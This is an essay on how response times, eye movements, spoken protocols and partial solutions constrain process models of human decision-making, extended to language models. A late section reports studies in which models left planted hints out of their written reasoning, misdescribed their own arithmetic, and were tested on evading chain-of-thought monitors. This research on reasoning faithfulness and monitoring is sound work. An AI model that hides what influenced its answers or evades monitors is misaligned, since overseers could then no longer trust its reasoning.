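Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown (2014), in *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models*, found the proof unsurprising because a model with infinitely flexible parameters can fit any data. They said this is why nobody had proposed such a model in over half a century of work. They also rejected the conclusion that existing models succeed because of assumptions about how the parameters vary. Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon (2014), in *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model*, defended the drift-diffusion model, which its users understand to include real noise during each decision.

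The reply seems right about the models that people actually fit. A drift-diffusion model whose drifts follow a bell curve can fail to fit the data, so a good fit is some evidence for it. But that evidence supports the model's assumptions as a whole, and testing any one of them may take more. In simulations based on real data, *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints* (Jones, 2021) found that a model with a fixed starting point could closely mimic the standard model, in which the starting point varies from trial to trial. Many modellers had thought this variation was necessary to fit real data. The simulations kept as much noise as the original drift-diffusion model and allowed only drift distributions with a single peak. Even under these fairly realistic restrictions, choices and response times were not enough to determine whether the starting point varies.

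### What experiments can add

An experimenter can often tell apart two processes that mimic each other by changing something that should affect only one part of the process. In Townsend's two-item example, the experimenter might make either item harder, so that checking it takes 200 milliseconds on average instead of 100. If the person checks both items at once, making one harder raises the average time to finish both from 150 milliseconds to 233.

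By the additive-factors logic described earlier, a person who checks the items one after the other, with each difficulty affecting only its own check, should then take 317 milliseconds when both are hard. A person who checks both at once takes only 300 milliseconds, because the two delays partly overlap. The serial process could match this time only if making one item harder also changed the time spent checking the other. The experimenter would need some reason to believe in such an effect, and could look for separate evidence of it.

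The same approach can test the drift-diffusion model. Anna, with v = 1 and a = 2, is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 seconds on average to decide. Suppose an experimenter asks her to hurry, and her average decision time drops to 0.23 seconds. If the request has changed only how much evidence she waits for, a must have fallen to 1. With no parameters left to adjust, the model then predicts that she will be right 73% of the time. If she is still right 88% of the time, either the model is wrong or the request changed something else as well.

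Jones and Dzhafarov examined how much these assumptions about single effects constrain a model. Most of them place no limit on a model whose variability is unrestricted, since the modeller can choose a new distribution of speeds for each level of difficulty. The exception is the assumption that asking people to hurry does not change the speed of accumulation, because one distribution must then fit both the careful and the hurried answers. Jones and Dzhafarov consider that assumption theoretically questionable. Someone in a hurry might, for instance, also look less carefully at the dots, which would slow accumulation. Experimenters therefore need to restrict variability as well as design the right experiment, and to choose both the restrictions and the design before they see the results.

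Fixing predictions in advance also limits the modeller's freedom to explain a result after the fact, which was Pylyshyn's worry about computational theories. A researcher can fit a model in one condition and predict another, as Clithero did for new choices. Another safeguard is to hide from analysts what differed between the conditions. For *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, seventeen teams analysed the same 14 data sets, each comparing two conditions. Their models are supposed to separate the ease of the task from people's caution, their bias and the time they take to see and respond. Because the teams did not know whether the organisers had changed, for example, the difficulty or the instructions, they could not pick the explanation that suited the design.

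Valid conclusions also depend on a close match between the task and the model's assumptions, according to *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025). A decision about moving dots, made in under a second, comes close to the model's assumption of a single running total. A chess player choosing among thirty legal moves may examine several, drop one and come back to it. Nothing in the two-boundary model corresponds to those steps, though the model might still fit the player's response times.

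Some researchers use neural networks to fit or compare models of this kind, especially when a model has no convenient formula for the probability of a set of times. To fit a model, they simulate it many times with known settings, train a network to recover the settings from the simulated data, and then give it data from real people. To compare two models, they simulate both and train the network to identify which one produced each data set. Such a network can be very good at finding differences that a researcher would miss, but it cannot distinguish models that mimic each other exactly. If a researcher trained it on response times from Townsend's parallel and serial processes, it would be right half the time, however many examples it had, because both processes produce the same distribution of times. It can also choose only between the models that the researcher simulated.

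## What do eye movements and information search add?

Unlike a response time, a record of where someone looked shows which information they looked at first, how long they spent on it and where they looked next. Two processes that take equally long can differ in this sequence. A person who weighs a prize by its probability has to combine two numbers from the same gamble, whereas a person who compares two prizes has to look from one gamble to the other. Psychologists used this difference to test the priority heuristic, the account of choices between gambles that Jarecki and her colleagues counted as a process model.

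### A rule that predicts choices

Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, set out the following steps for two gambles that each have two possible gains:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower probability.
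3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The heuristic rounds the tenth in the first step to a convenient number, such as 10, 20, 50 or 100.

Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who devised prospect theory, offered people a choice between a certain 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing, and 80% took the certain gain. The heuristic also picks the certain gain, without using the probabilities. A tenth of the largest gain is 400, which rounds to 500, and the minimum gains, 3,000 and 0, differ by more than that. When the choice was between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, 65% of people took the chance of 4,000. Here both minimum gains are 0 and the chances of getting nothing, 80% and 75%, are too close to decide, so the heuristic compares the maximum gains and also picks the 4,000. Nobody who maximises expected utility could make both choices,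 because the first requires 3,000 to be worth more than four-fifths as much as 4,000, and the second requires it to be worth less.

The heuristic can also produce circular preferences, as people sometimes do. Tversky used five gambles that ranged from a 29% chance of $5.00 to a 46% chance of $4.00. When people chose between neighbouring gambles, whose chances of winning differed by 4 or 5 percentage points, most took the larger prize. When they chose between the two extremes, 17 points apart, most took the better chance. The heuristic reproduces this pattern, which a theory that gives each gamble a fixed value cannot do.

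Across 260 problems from four earlier sets, the heuristic predicted the majority choice 87% of the time. Three theories that weight each payoff and add up the results were correct 79%, 77% (the later version of prospect theory) and 69% of the time. Each of these theories has three to six adjustable parameters, and Brandstätter and colleagues took the values from other data so that no theory was fitted to the choices it was predicting. The heuristic has fixed thresholds and no adjustable parameters.

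The priority heuristic does badly when one gamble is much better than the other. Offered a 74% chance of 88 or an 86% chance of 19, it picks the 19, because that gamble's chance of winning nothing is 12 percentage points lower. Most people took the 88. Majority choices are also easier to predict than individual ones. In a later experiment, reported in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues, 2013), the heuristic predicted 62.6% of individual choices, against 58.9% for the best theory that weights and adds.

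Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students to test the heuristic's predictions. The median choice between two-outcome gambles took 9.3 seconds when the heuristic needed one comparison and 10.1 seconds when it needed three. For gambles with five outcomes, the times were 10.3 and 11.8 seconds. The differences are in the predicted direction, but they are weak evidence for the heuristic. A problem needs three comparisons only if the gambles have similar minimum gains and similar probabilities, and a person who accumulates evidence for each gamble would probably also be slower when the gambles are alike.

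### Opening boxes

Mouselab is a computer program that hides each number in a choice problem behind a box. Participants open a box with the mouse to see its number, and the program records which boxes they open, in what order and for how long. *Process Models Deserve Process Data* (Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen, 2008) used such data to test the priority heuristic. The heuristic captured some of the variation in how much people attended to the outcomes, but it failed to account for how often they moved between an outcome and its own probability. One would expect these moves from someone who multiplies the two.

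Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig pointed out in *Postscript*, a reply published the same year, that only 3 of the 28 tests had gone significantly against the heuristic. Pachur and colleagues later counted 11 in its favour and 14 with no significant difference. The tally settles little, because both sides agreed that the test of moves between outcomes and probabilities mattered most but disagreed about what it showed.

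The dispute is partly about how people read the gambles. The heuristic's defenders assume that people begin by reading all eight numbers once, one gamble after the other, because they have to find the two minimum gains before they can compare them. This takes seven moves, four of them between an outcome and its probability. If the first comparison decides the choice, the person makes one more move, from one minimum gain to the other, so four of the eight moves, or 50%, are between an outcome and its probability. A person who calculates expected values reads everything and then goes through it all again, which makes 8 such moves out of 14, or 57%. The two predictions therefore differ by only seven percentage points on the measure that both sides thought most important.

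Pachur and colleagues, who included all three of the heuristic's inventors, tested these predictions on 40 students. Each student made 24 choices between gambles with similar expected values. On problems that the first comparison should settle, the students moved between boxes as follows.

| Type of move | Priority heuristic | Weighting and adding | Random opening | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
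| Between an outcome and its own probability | 50% | 57% | 14% | 36% |
| Other moves within a gamble | 25% | 29% | 29% | 19% |
| Same feature, other gamble | 25% | 14% | 14% | 24% |

The observed shares add up to only about 80%, because people also made moves that neither account includes, such as from a prize in one gamble to a probability in the other. The heuristic came closer to the observed shares than weighting and adding did on all three types of move, and also for problems that needed two or three comparisons. But the margin was modest and depends on the assumption about reading. When the researchers assumed instead that people read from left to right regardless of how the gambles were arranged on the screen, both accounts fitted worse.

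The number of times people opened each box did not fit the heuristic. It predicts twice as many looks at the minimum outcomes as at the maximum ones whenever one or two comparisons are enough. Across all problems, people opened the maximum outcomes slightly more often, at 29.5% of openings against 27.0%. The heuristic also predicts more openings when it needs more comparisons, but the average fell from 13.2 for one comparison to 11.9 for three. Weighting and adding had a smaller error on this measure, though it predicts equal attention to every kind of number, as random opening does. Pachur and colleagues concluded that the number of openings depends mainly on how similar the gambles are, and at most weakly on how much weight people give to each feature. If they are right, researchers will often be wrong to treat attention as a measure of importance.

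The recording method may also affect the result. Brandstätter and colleagues noted that in the older studies, spoken reports gave the most evidence of comparisons across gambles, followed by eye tracking and then Mouselab. Opening a box in Mouselab takes a deliberate hand movement, so people may look less often than they would if they only had to move their eyes.

### Following the eyes

In eye-tracking studies, people see all the numbers at once while a camera records where they look. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* reports that people looked at probabilities and amounts about equally often, returned to both, and moved mostly between a probability and an amount in the same gamble. This pattern hardly depended on the numbers, except that people looked many more times before choosing when the gambles had similar probabilities. That is hard to explain with the priority heuristic, in which the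 numbers determine which comparisons a person makes. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* also found that people searched mostly within gambles. *How to study cognitive decision algorithms* reports an experiment that varied the priority heuristic's three features independently and also found no support for the heuristic.

The priority heuristic therefore looks wrong as a general account of how people choose between gambles, but it may still describe some choices. In their second experiment, Pachur and colleagues found that people seemed to rely on it more when the gambles had similar expected values, and to trade off prizes against probabilities more when one gamble was clearly better. Siegler's young children also switched methods to suit the problem.

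Both eye-tracking studies of gambles found that as people approached a decision, they looked more and more at the gamble they were about to choose. The priority heuristic does not address this shift. *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice* found that it began about two-thirds of the way through the decision.

### Gaze inside the equation

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) proposed that looking at an option helps to determine the choice. In their experiment, hungry people rated snacks and then chose between pairs of them while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The researchers adapted the drift-diffusion model so that a person gives less weight to the item they are not looking at, and called the result the attentional drift-diffusion model. If r_L and r_R are the ratings of the left and right snacks, the running total of evidence moves towards the left boundary at an average speed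 of

d(r_L − θr_R) while the person looks left, and

d(θr_L − r_R) while the person looks right.

Here d sets the overall speed, and θ is the fraction of its value that an item keeps while the person looks at the other one. If θ is 1, gaze has no effect and the model is the ordinary one. Krajbich and his colleagues estimated θ at about 0.3.

Suppose d is 0.2 per second, the left snack is rated 6 and the right one 4. While the person looks left, the total moves towards the left boundary at 0.2 × (6 − 1.2) = 0.96 per second. While they look right, it moves at 0.2 × (1.8 − 4) = −0.44 per second, towards the worse snack. If they divide their time equally, the total still drifts towards the better snack, at 0.26 per second instead of 0.40 without the discount. If they spend 70% of the time looking at the worse snack, the average drift is about −0.02 per second, so the choice depends almost entirely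 on the noise.

The model predicts that people choosing between two equally liked snacks will more often pick the one they have looked at longer. They should also tend to choose the item they looked at last, unless they like it much less than the other. Their last look should be shorter than earlier ones because the decision cuts it off. The recorded choices and eye movements showed all of these patterns.

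The model describes how looking affects choice but not why people look where they do. To simulate choices, the researchers drew the lengths of the looks from the recorded data and assumed that people do not look at a snack longer because they like it more. If that assumption is wrong, some of the link between gaze and choice could run the other way. A person who has nearly decided on the left snack may look at it because they are about to take it. The finding that people look increasingly at the gamble they go on to choose fits this explanation, but it also fits the attentional model, because the total is most likely to reach an item's boundary while the person is looking at that item.

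Researchers can separate the two explanations by controlling how long people see each item. Armel, Beaumel and Rangel (2008) showed people one item for longer than the other. People chose a food they liked somewhat more often if they had seen it for longer, and an item they disliked somewhat less often. The equation predicts both results, because looking at an item makes its rating count in full, and a disliked item's rating is negative.

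The effect of gaze on choice may explain only a small part of the link between them. Ghaffari and Fiedler (2018) studied moral choices and choices that affected other people. They showed participants the options one at a time, in a sequence copied from the gaze of people who had decided freely. They estimated that this effect accounted for at most about 11% of the link, and attributed the rest to the preferences people were forming. The share may differ for snacks, which people choose in a second or two, but the result makes it risky to infer causation from gaze records alone.

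That problem affects how researchers interpret differences between people. In *The formation of preference in risky choice*, people who looked more at the larger of two prizes also chose the riskier gambles more often, with a correlation of .58. The attentional model explains this if looking at a large prize makes it count for more, but it could also be that people who like risk look for large prizes. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk* compared choosing between gambles with bidding for them. When choosing, people looked more at gambles with a good chance of a modest prize (8.7 looks on average) than at gambles with a larger but less likely prize (7.6). When bidding, they looked more at the gambles with the larger prize (13.6 looks against 12.1). Their preferences reversed in the same way. The task changed both gaze and preference, so it remains unclear whether one changed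 the other.

### Looking for a better move

A person choosing between two snacks has only two things to look at, but a chess player faces far more possibilities than anyone could examine, so where they look is a large part of their search.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed expert chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known sequence of five moves and a less familiar sequence of three. After finding the familiar one, players said they were looking for something better, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at squares that mattered for the solution they had already found. Players of this strength could find the shorter sequence in a version of the position where the familiar one did not work, so difficulty alone does not explain why they missed it in the original. This is the Einstellung effect, named after the German word for a mental set,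 in which a first idea prompted by familiar features keeps a person from finding a better one.

The players' moves alone would show that they missed the shorter mate. Their times would show that they kept thinking after finding the longer one, and what they said would suggest that they spent this time examining alternatives. A process-level model based on those three kinds of evidence would probably include a broad search of the board after the first solution, but the eye movements suggest that the search stayed narrow.

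However, the eye movements do not show what a player was thinking during each look. A player who was trying to shorten the five-move sequence, or checking it for a mistake, would look at the same squares and could truthfully report looking for something better. Strong players can also take in pieces near where they are looking, so they may consider a square without looking directly at it. The eye movements are therefore stronger evidence that the search did not spread evenly over the board than they are of what the players were calculating.

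### Networks that predict gaze

Since gaze is easy to record in large quantities, researchers have trained neural networks to predict it. For photographs, the usual network takes the image and assigns each point a probability that a viewer will look there. Part of the prediction is easy, because people tend to look near the centre of a photograph whatever it shows. The networks also learn that people look at faces and text, and the best networks predict a viewer's gaze almost as accurately as one can from where other people looked in the same picture.

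Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025), in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, tested how well this accuracy carries over to new data. When they applied a network trained on one collection of images and eye movements to another, its performance fell by about 40%. They then built a network in which fewer than 20 numbers could vary between collections, such as how strongly people favour the centre and how widely their looks spread. Adjusting only those numbers closed more than three-quarters of the gap. Much of the original error therefore came from differences in gaze between collections, while what the network had learned about image content largely carried over. Such a network predicts where people look in pictures but does not explain why a viewer looks at one thing after another.

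A map of probabilities leaves out the order of the looks, which was the evidence at issue in the priority heuristic dispute. Someone who reads two gambles one after the other and someone who compares them feature by feature can both look at every number exactly once, which would produce identical maps. Other networks predict each look from the ones before it, so they can learn the order without learning the reason for it. For example, a program could choose the next Mouselab box at random, with the moves in the proportions that Pachur and colleagues observed. It would match those proportions better than the priority heuristic or weighting and adding, because it copies them, but it would never compare two gambles or choose one.

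Reading allows a direct comparison of a network with a process model. In E-Z Reader, a model that psychologists have developed since the late 1990s, a reader starts to plan the next eye movement after a rough check that a word is familiar, and shifts attention to the next word only after identifying the current one. Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a network called Eyettention on sentences and the eye movements of people reading them. It predicted the order in which people look at words more accurately than earlier models of reading. But it has no stage that corresponds to identifying a word, and could predict well by learning that readers skip short, common words and stay longer on rare ones.

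The two models would make different predictions for an experiment that Keith Rayner introduced in 1975. A computer shows one word in the reader's side vision and swaps it for another as the eyes move towards it. Readers usually take longer over the new word than they would have without the swap, because they had already begun to process the old one. E-Z Reader can explain the delay, since in that model attention moves to the next word before the eyes do. A network that receives only the final text would predict the same reading time with and without the swap, because its input is the same in both cases.

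Where people look in a video game also helps predict what they will do next. Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained one network to predict where people look while playing Atari games, and gave its predictions to a second network that learned to imitate the players' actions. This made the second network better at predicting those actions and at playing. The gain shows that the predicted gaze helped pick out the parts of the screen that matter for the next action, which a network might otherwise need many more examples to discover. It does not show how the player selected them. A player's eyes may jump to where a ball will land because the player has worked out its path. A network could predict the jump by working out the path too, or by learning that players look near the bottom of the screen whenever a ball is falling. An experimenter could test which the network does by making the ball bounce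 at unfamiliar angles and giving players time to adjust.

The chess positions would be a harder test. A network trained on the gaze of many players could learn that they look at the squares of well-known checkmates. It might then correctly predict that the experts would keep looking at the five-move solution, even if it had found neither checkmate itself.

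## What do partial solutions and spoken reports add?

Partial solutions often show what someone is working out, whereas eye movements show only which part of a problem they are attending to. A pupil multiplying 47 by 36 who has written 282 has multiplied 47 by 6 and still has to multiply it by 30. When people write nothing down, psychologists can ask them to talk while they work. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built a theory of problem solving on transcripts of such talk, called protocols, and the method became known as protocol analysis.

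### A puzzle with one answer

One of their puzzles was the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver is told only that D is 5. The solution is 526485 + 197485 = 723970. Everyone who solves the puzzle gives this answer, so it contains no information about how they found it. Response times provide a little information. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and a person who tried five a minute would need about 50 days to try them all. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less, so they are not trying digits blindly.

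The order in which people find the digits is more informative. Simon and Newell report in *Human Problem Solving* that solvers all follow roughly the same sequence: T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then N and B, and finally O. The arithmetic explains most of this order. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 makes T = 0 and carries 1. In the column O + E = O, E must be 0 or 9, and T is already 0, so E is 9. The second column from the right adds two Ls and the carried 1 to give R, so R is odd. R is also more than 5, because the left-hand column adds G to 5 to give R. Since 9 is taken, R is 7. A solver who always works on the column with the fewest unknowns can find six letters this way without guessing.

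Simon and Newell took the shared order as evidence that people work on one thing at a time and can keep only a few items in mind. Someone who replaces each letter with its digit as soon as they know it has almost nothing to remember. But a solver with a much better memory might follow the same order, because the puzzle offers few other quick routes. Simon and Newell's chess example is stronger evidence. Players who thought aloud for the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot followed one line of moves until they could judge the result, then went back to the starting position and followed another. Chess does not require this method, and a program called MATER, which kept a list of promising positions and continued from the best one, seemed to search more efficiently. People probably avoid MATER's method because they cannot hold the list in their heads.

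### Rules for a single solver

Newell also modelled individual solvers. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) uses the transcript of a solver called S3, whom the experimenter had told to say whatever came to mind, however trivial. The model is a production system, an ordered list of if-then rules. At each step, the program applies the first rule whose condition matches what the solver knows and adds the result to that knowledge. S3's session began roughly as follows.

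| What S3 said, in substance | Rule | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Each D is 5, so T is zero | If you know a letter's digit, find a column with that letter and work on it | T = 0, carry 1 |
| Are there any other Ts? No | The same rule, applied to T | None |
| Two Ls equal an R, and I'm carrying a 1 | If you want a letter's digit, find a column with that letter and work on it | R is odd |

The transcript shows that S3 searched for another T, but the finished sum and the order of the digits do not. The rule that explains how S3 found T = 0 also predicts this search. A model that found the right digits in the right order without looking for another T would fit the written work and still be wrong about S3. The rules in the table are also incomplete. S3 worked through the column of Ls twice, and the program would need more rules to recognise that a second attempt was needed.

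A model's fit is less impressive when the modeller wrote its rules for one person after reading that person's transcript, as Newell did. The analysis also has to fill gaps in what the person said. Because analysis by hand is slow, Waterman and Newell wrote a program, PAS-I, that turned a transcript into a sequence of operations. When the solver used a fact without explaining it, such as R = 7, the program worked backwards through the puzzle's columns to find a chain of operations that could have produced it. Waterman and Newell had not yet checked whether other descriptions would fit the same transcript equally well. A stricter test would be to write the rules from one puzzle and use them to predict the same person's remarks on the next.

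### When people can report their own thinking

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known attack on spoken reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. In other experiments, people explaining their own behaviour were no more accurate than observers who guessed at the causes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves with plausible theories about why anyone would act that way.

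In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied with a theory of how people produce a report. People can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If it is already in words, they can say it directly, and if it is an image, they have to translate it first. Neither should change the course of their thinking, though translating may slow them down. Problems arise when the experimenter asks for something that people would not otherwise have attended to, such as their reasons. They then have to infer an answer, and the extra work can change how they do the task. For example, a person who must justify a choice may start looking for the option that is easiest to defend.

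According to the theory, people should talk during the task, since they forget intermediate steps quickly. The experimenter should let them practise on an unrelated task, remind them to keep talking and never ask them to explain. Retrospective questions should concern a particular trial, because "How did you do these tasks?" invites people to theorize about themselves. Someone who has done a task many times may have no intermediate steps left to report. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) supports the rule about timing, since people who talked while deciding revealed more intermediate steps than people who reported afterwards.

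Ericsson and Simon also distinguish between claiming to have had a thought and stating the thought itself. Someone who agrees that they used subgoals may be guessing what a sensible solver would do. But if they immediately name a subgoal that suits the problem and fits their other behaviour, that is hard to explain unless they had it while solving the problem. Siegler also checked children's reports against their behaviour, by sorting their response times according to what they said.

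By these rules, the shoppers' reports were bound to be unreliable, because the question came after the choice, asked for a cause, and concerned something the shoppers had probably not noticed. S3's remark that R is odd meets all the conditions. So the two sets of findings are compatible, but Ericsson and Simon's defence also limits what protocols can show. If influences that people do not notice can decide a choice, a protocol may leave out what decided it even when the person reports honestly. Waterman and Newell's rules describe what S3 worked out and in what order. A habit of looking at the right-hand side first might have shaped that order without S3 mentioning it.

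Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give a protocol that conflicts with other data. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data*, imagine an experiment in which people choose between gambles as prospect theory predicts but rarely mention gains, losses, probabilities or anything else in the theory. They expect most researchers would keep the theory and dismiss the protocols. That is reasonable if the theory claims only to predict choices. For a process-level model, they argue, the protocols should count as much as the choices. Still, a protocol that doesn't mention probabilities is weak evidence that people ignored them, since it might be incomplete. A protocol full of comparisons that the theory rules out would be much stronger evidence against it.

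### Five cups and a ball

Language models also produce intermediate steps. Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which each layer lets every position in a text draw on information from earlier positions. A transformer writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and runs a forward pass on all the text so far to produce each token. This matters for problems with linked steps, such as tracking a ball that starts under cup 1 while someone shuffles five cups five times. Each row of the table lists where the contents of each cup go.

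| Shuffle | From cup 1 | From cup 2 | From cup 3 | From cup 4 | From cup 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The ball goes to cups 3, 5, 2, 2 and finally 4. A network that writes all five numbers needs only one lookup for each, in the row for the next shuffle and the column for the number it wrote last. A network that must answer "4" immediately has to do the equivalent of all five lookups in one forward pass.

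Training on the intermediate steps makes the task much easier to learn. Five cups can be shuffled in 120 ways, so there are about 124 billion different problems with five shuffles and any starting cup, but only 600 versions of a single step (five positions times 120 shuffles). The steps are also more informative to a researcher than the final answer alone. Someone guessing would name the right final cup one time in five, but would get the position after every one of the five shuffles right only once in 3,125.

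A network with enough layers could still answer in one pass, but it would not have to follow the ball through each shuffle. In the first round, it could combine the first shuffle with the second and the third with the fourth. It could then combine the two results in the second round and add the fifth shuffle in the third. This takes three rounds instead of five, and the network never computes where the ball is after the third shuffle, which a person watching the cups would know. Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that transformers can use such shortcuts for any process with a fixed number of possible states. They also found that ordinary training can produce shortcuts, which tend to be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

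Even with shortcuts, a network probably needs more layers as the list of shuffles grows. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit of fixed depth can solve these problems if its components can take majority votes and their number grows only moderately with the size of the input. Following a ball through any number of shuffles of five cups is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC¹, whose circuits may become slowly deeper as the input grows. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that the two classes differ. If they do, no transformer of fixed depth and limited precision can follow the ball in one pass for every length of list.

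Written steps remove this limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough for a class of problems that includes the cups. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows the same way. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They also do not rule out that a network with a few dozen layers might solve a problem with only five shuffles in a single pass.

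### Steps that the answer does not depend on

When a model writes 3, 5, 2, 2, 4, its last forward pass can read both the earlier numbers and the original table, so it may use the numbers or work out the answer from the table alone. One can test this by changing the third number from 2 to 1 before the model continues. If the model relies on its steps, it should then write 5 and 3. If it still finishes with 4, the answer came from somewhere else. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models depended less on what they had written.

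A model's account of its own arithmetic can be wrong in the way that the shoppers' reasons were. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the total while another found the last digit, together giving 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned from human text how people explain addition, but it did not calculate the sum that way. By Ericsson and Simon's rules, the question was retrospective and called for an inference. Reasoning written before an answer is more plausibly part of the process, but it can also misdescribe that process.

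To measure whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers plant a hint in the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both trained to write long reasoning before answering, mentioned the hint 25% and 39% of the time on average. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

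Other tests give much lower rates of unfaithfulness. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. The two percentages for Claude measure different things. Researchers chose the planted hint because a model can use it without writing anything, whereas the paired questions catch only biases that a model already has, and only when they lead to a contradiction.

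The cups example suggests that written steps should be most trustworthy as evidence of the process on problems that the model cannot solve without them. A model can take a professor's suggestion in a single pass, so its reasoning need not mention it. If a hint takes several linked steps to decode, the model may have to write them down. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, made hints harder to use in this way and found that the models' reasoning then revealed them far more often. The models needed substantial help, such as detailed instructions written by people, to hide what they were doing. Even on these problems, written steps are weak evidence about unspoken influences on which step the model takes next, just as S3's transcript is.

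### Training on thoughts

If spoken steps constrain a model of a person, one could train a network to predict them. Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune (2023) did something close to this in *Thought Cloning*. Their network learned to move through a simulated grid of rooms and follow instructions, such as fetching a particular object. At each step, one part of the network produced a thought in English, and another part used it to choose an action. The network learned faster than one trained only on actions and did better on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers could also stop it when a thought it produced contained a forbidden plan.

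Hu and Clune generated the thoughts by translating the subgoals of a program that solved the tasks into English sentences. To imitate the noise in human thinking, they also inserted occasional stretches of random thoughts and random actions. But human protocols have gaps, and even their dead ends can have a reason, as S3's search for another T did. The experiment shows that a stream of mostly accurate subgoals helps a network learn to act, but not how much a network would gain from what people actually say.

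Developers of reasoning models have mostly started instead with a model trained on human text and then rewarded it for correct answers, which favors whatever reasoning leads to them. This reasoning often reads like a person thinking aloud, with doubts and second attempts, but nobody has fitted it to the order in which a particular person thinks.

Language models have also made it practical to collect protocols on a scale Newell could not have managed by hand. For *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Wurgaft and colleagues recorded 640 people trying to combine four numbers to make 24. They used language models to transcribe the speech and turn it into graphs of the solutions each person tried, much as Waterman and Newell had hoped to do with PAS-I. A network trained on such data could learn to predict what a person will say next, perhaps by trying combinations of numbers as the person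 does, or by learning that people usually start with multiplication. Changing one of the four numbers halfway through a transcript would help distinguish the two, because a network working through combinations should drop those that depended on the old number.

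## What do game players' thinking times show about their planning?

Online chess sites have recorded the position and the player's thinking time for each of hundreds of millions of moves. Psychologists and economists have used these records to study whether players think longer when thinking is more useful, and whether they stop at the right moment.

### When thinking pays

A player with ten minutes for a whole game cannot examine every position closely, so it makes sense to move quickly when further thought is unlikely to change the move and to slow down when it might. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the chosen move from further thinking. A player who used time well would keep thinking only while this value exceeded the value of saving the time for later moves.

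Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, estimated this value for positions from about 12.5 million games on the website Lichess. They used Stockfish, a chess engine that can search to different depths. At depth 1, it evaluates only the positions that would arise immediately after each possible move. At depth 15, it looks about 15 moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, and plays better than a grandmaster. The researchers used the depth-1 choice as a stand-in for the move a player would make without planning, and the depth-15 choice for the move a player could find by planning. They converted the engine's scores into chances of winning, using the results of real games. The benefit of computation is then

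ΔU = U(depth-15 choice) − U(depth-1 choice),

where U is the chance of winning after a move, as judged by the deeper search.

In one of their examples, the depth-1 search selects a pawn capture with Black's queen. The deeper search finds that this leaves Black's king undefended and lets White force checkmate, starting with a rook sacrifice, so it selects an offer to exchange queens instead. If the capture left Black a 10% chance of winning and the exchange a 45% chance, the benefit would be 0.35. In another example, both searches select the same rook capture, so the benefit is 0.

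Thinking time rose with the benefit in all 11 of the site's standard time controls. In ten-minute games, players took about 6.7 seconds longer on average when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was 0. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds.

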